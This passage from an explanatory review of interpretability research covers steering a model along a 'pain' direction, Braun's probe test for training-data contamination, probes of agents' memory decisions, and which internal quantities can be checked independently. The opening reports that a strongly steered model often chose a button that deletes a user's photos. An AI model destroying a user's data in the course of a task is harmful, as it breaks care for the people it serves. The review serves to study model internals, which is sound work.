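The effect is large and fairly specific, and the model's accuracy on factual questions didn't change, but the effect doesn't look much like pain. Animals in pain will often work for a painkiller, whereas the steered model pressed a button that "relieves your pain" with no drawback less often than the unsteered model did (56% compared with 86%). The steered model was also less likely to delete the photos when it was told that the button would also relieve its pain (55%) than when it was offered no relief (75%).

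The choices also don't show that the steered model wants to cause harm. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, it gave the harmful button as its answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. The results also changed with steering strength. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on the position of the buttons.

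Without steering, the model never chose to delete the photos in 560 choices after a user had mistreated it, although such conversations activate the pain direction. The steering experiments therefore show that strong steering disrupts the model's avoidance of harm, but not that the direction has this effect in ordinary use. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the state does not appear to motivate the model to seek relief.

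### Contamination: a hidden quantity with a record

An outside user also cannot see whether a model was trained on a particular test question, but the training data record this. Developers need to know because a model that has memorised a test will get a misleadingly high score. In a preprint from August 2026, Braun tested whether a linear probe can detect such contamination.

A probe can pick up any difference between seen and unseen items, so Braun uses two controls. The first repeats the analysis with random labels, which exposes errors in the procedure. The second is the best classifier he can build from the text alone, using features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of letters.

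On WikiMIA, a popular test set that separates seen from unseen texts by date, the text-only classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Therefore, no probe result on that set can count as evidence of memory. On excerpts from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text, the classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so those sets are suitable for testing for memory.

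Subtracting the text-only score from the probe's score doesn't solve the problem, because the text-only score depends on how many features the analyst includes. In simulations without any contamination, this choice alone moved the false-positive rate from 3% to 99%. Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer:

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell\left(A_\ell - A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}\right), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0 .$$

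Here $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, and the placebo is its accuracy at separating two groups of *unseen* items that differ only in surface features. Because the weights add up to zero, subtracting the same text-only score from every layer's accuracy does not change the result.

The best test used a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its developers had deliberately added randomly chosen questions from a reasoning test to its training data, repeating each one 7 or 50 times. The remaining questions served as the unseen set. The text-only classifier performed at chance, as expected after a random split. One of Braun's four analyses gave a p-value of 0.0075, but it was for the questions repeated 7 times, and those repeated 50 times should have been easier to detect. The placebo estimate also varied more than the random results that Braun compared it with. When he included that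 variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and he reports no detection.

This doesn't show that the model has no memory of the questions, because the weights that cancel the text-only score would also cancel a memory signal that was equally strong in every layer. When the questions are selected randomly, the two sets differ only in exposure and by chance, so most of the correction is unnecessary and an ordinary permutation test of whether the probe's accuracy exceeds 50% would be valid. The record also lists only what the model saw, which it may not remember. Checking whether the model can complete the questions word for word would help show whether it remembers them.

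### Which inner quantities have an independent check?

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, studied language-model agents that carry out long tasks and must decide when to condense their history and when to retrieve something from it. Another language model labelled 72,912 decision points by whether the agent needed to condense or retrieve. Probes predicted the need to condense with an AUC of 0.831, compared with 0.758 for simple measures such as the length of the history. For the need to retrieve, the probes reached 0.765 and the simple measures 0.549.

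The labels are only the second model's judgement, but researchers can test whether an agent needs the information by supplying or withholding it and seeing whether the agent completes the task.

Sion tested a preregistered probe in symbolic worlds where the path the model didn't choose is known by construction. The probe identified that path correctly in both worlds of a pair 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the observed choice. According to Sion, even a successful probe wouldn't show whether the model had worked out the path or whether the path had influenced its choice.

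| Quantity | Available reference | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| An item was in the training data | Training records | Yes, especially with randomly added items |
| An agent needs earlier information | Another model's labels | Yes, through the effect on the task |
| The model considered another option | The options in a constructed world | Only for which options exist |
| The model believes a statement | Whether the statement is true | Not where the belief may be mistaken |
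| The model is in an emotional state or pain | Labels on text, behaviour | Only for particular predicted effects |

Belief may be the easiest of the missing cases to fix. Researchers could invent a river and train one copy of a model on texts in which the river flows north, and another on texts in which it flows south. If they did this with many invented facts, choosing at random which copy learns which version, a belief probe should give opposite readings for the same sentence in the two copies, and the researchers would know which reading to expect from each. They would still have to confirm that each copy relies on what it learned when it answers questions or makes plans. Nobody can build the same test for pain, because nobody knows what training would put a model in pain or how to confirm that it had.
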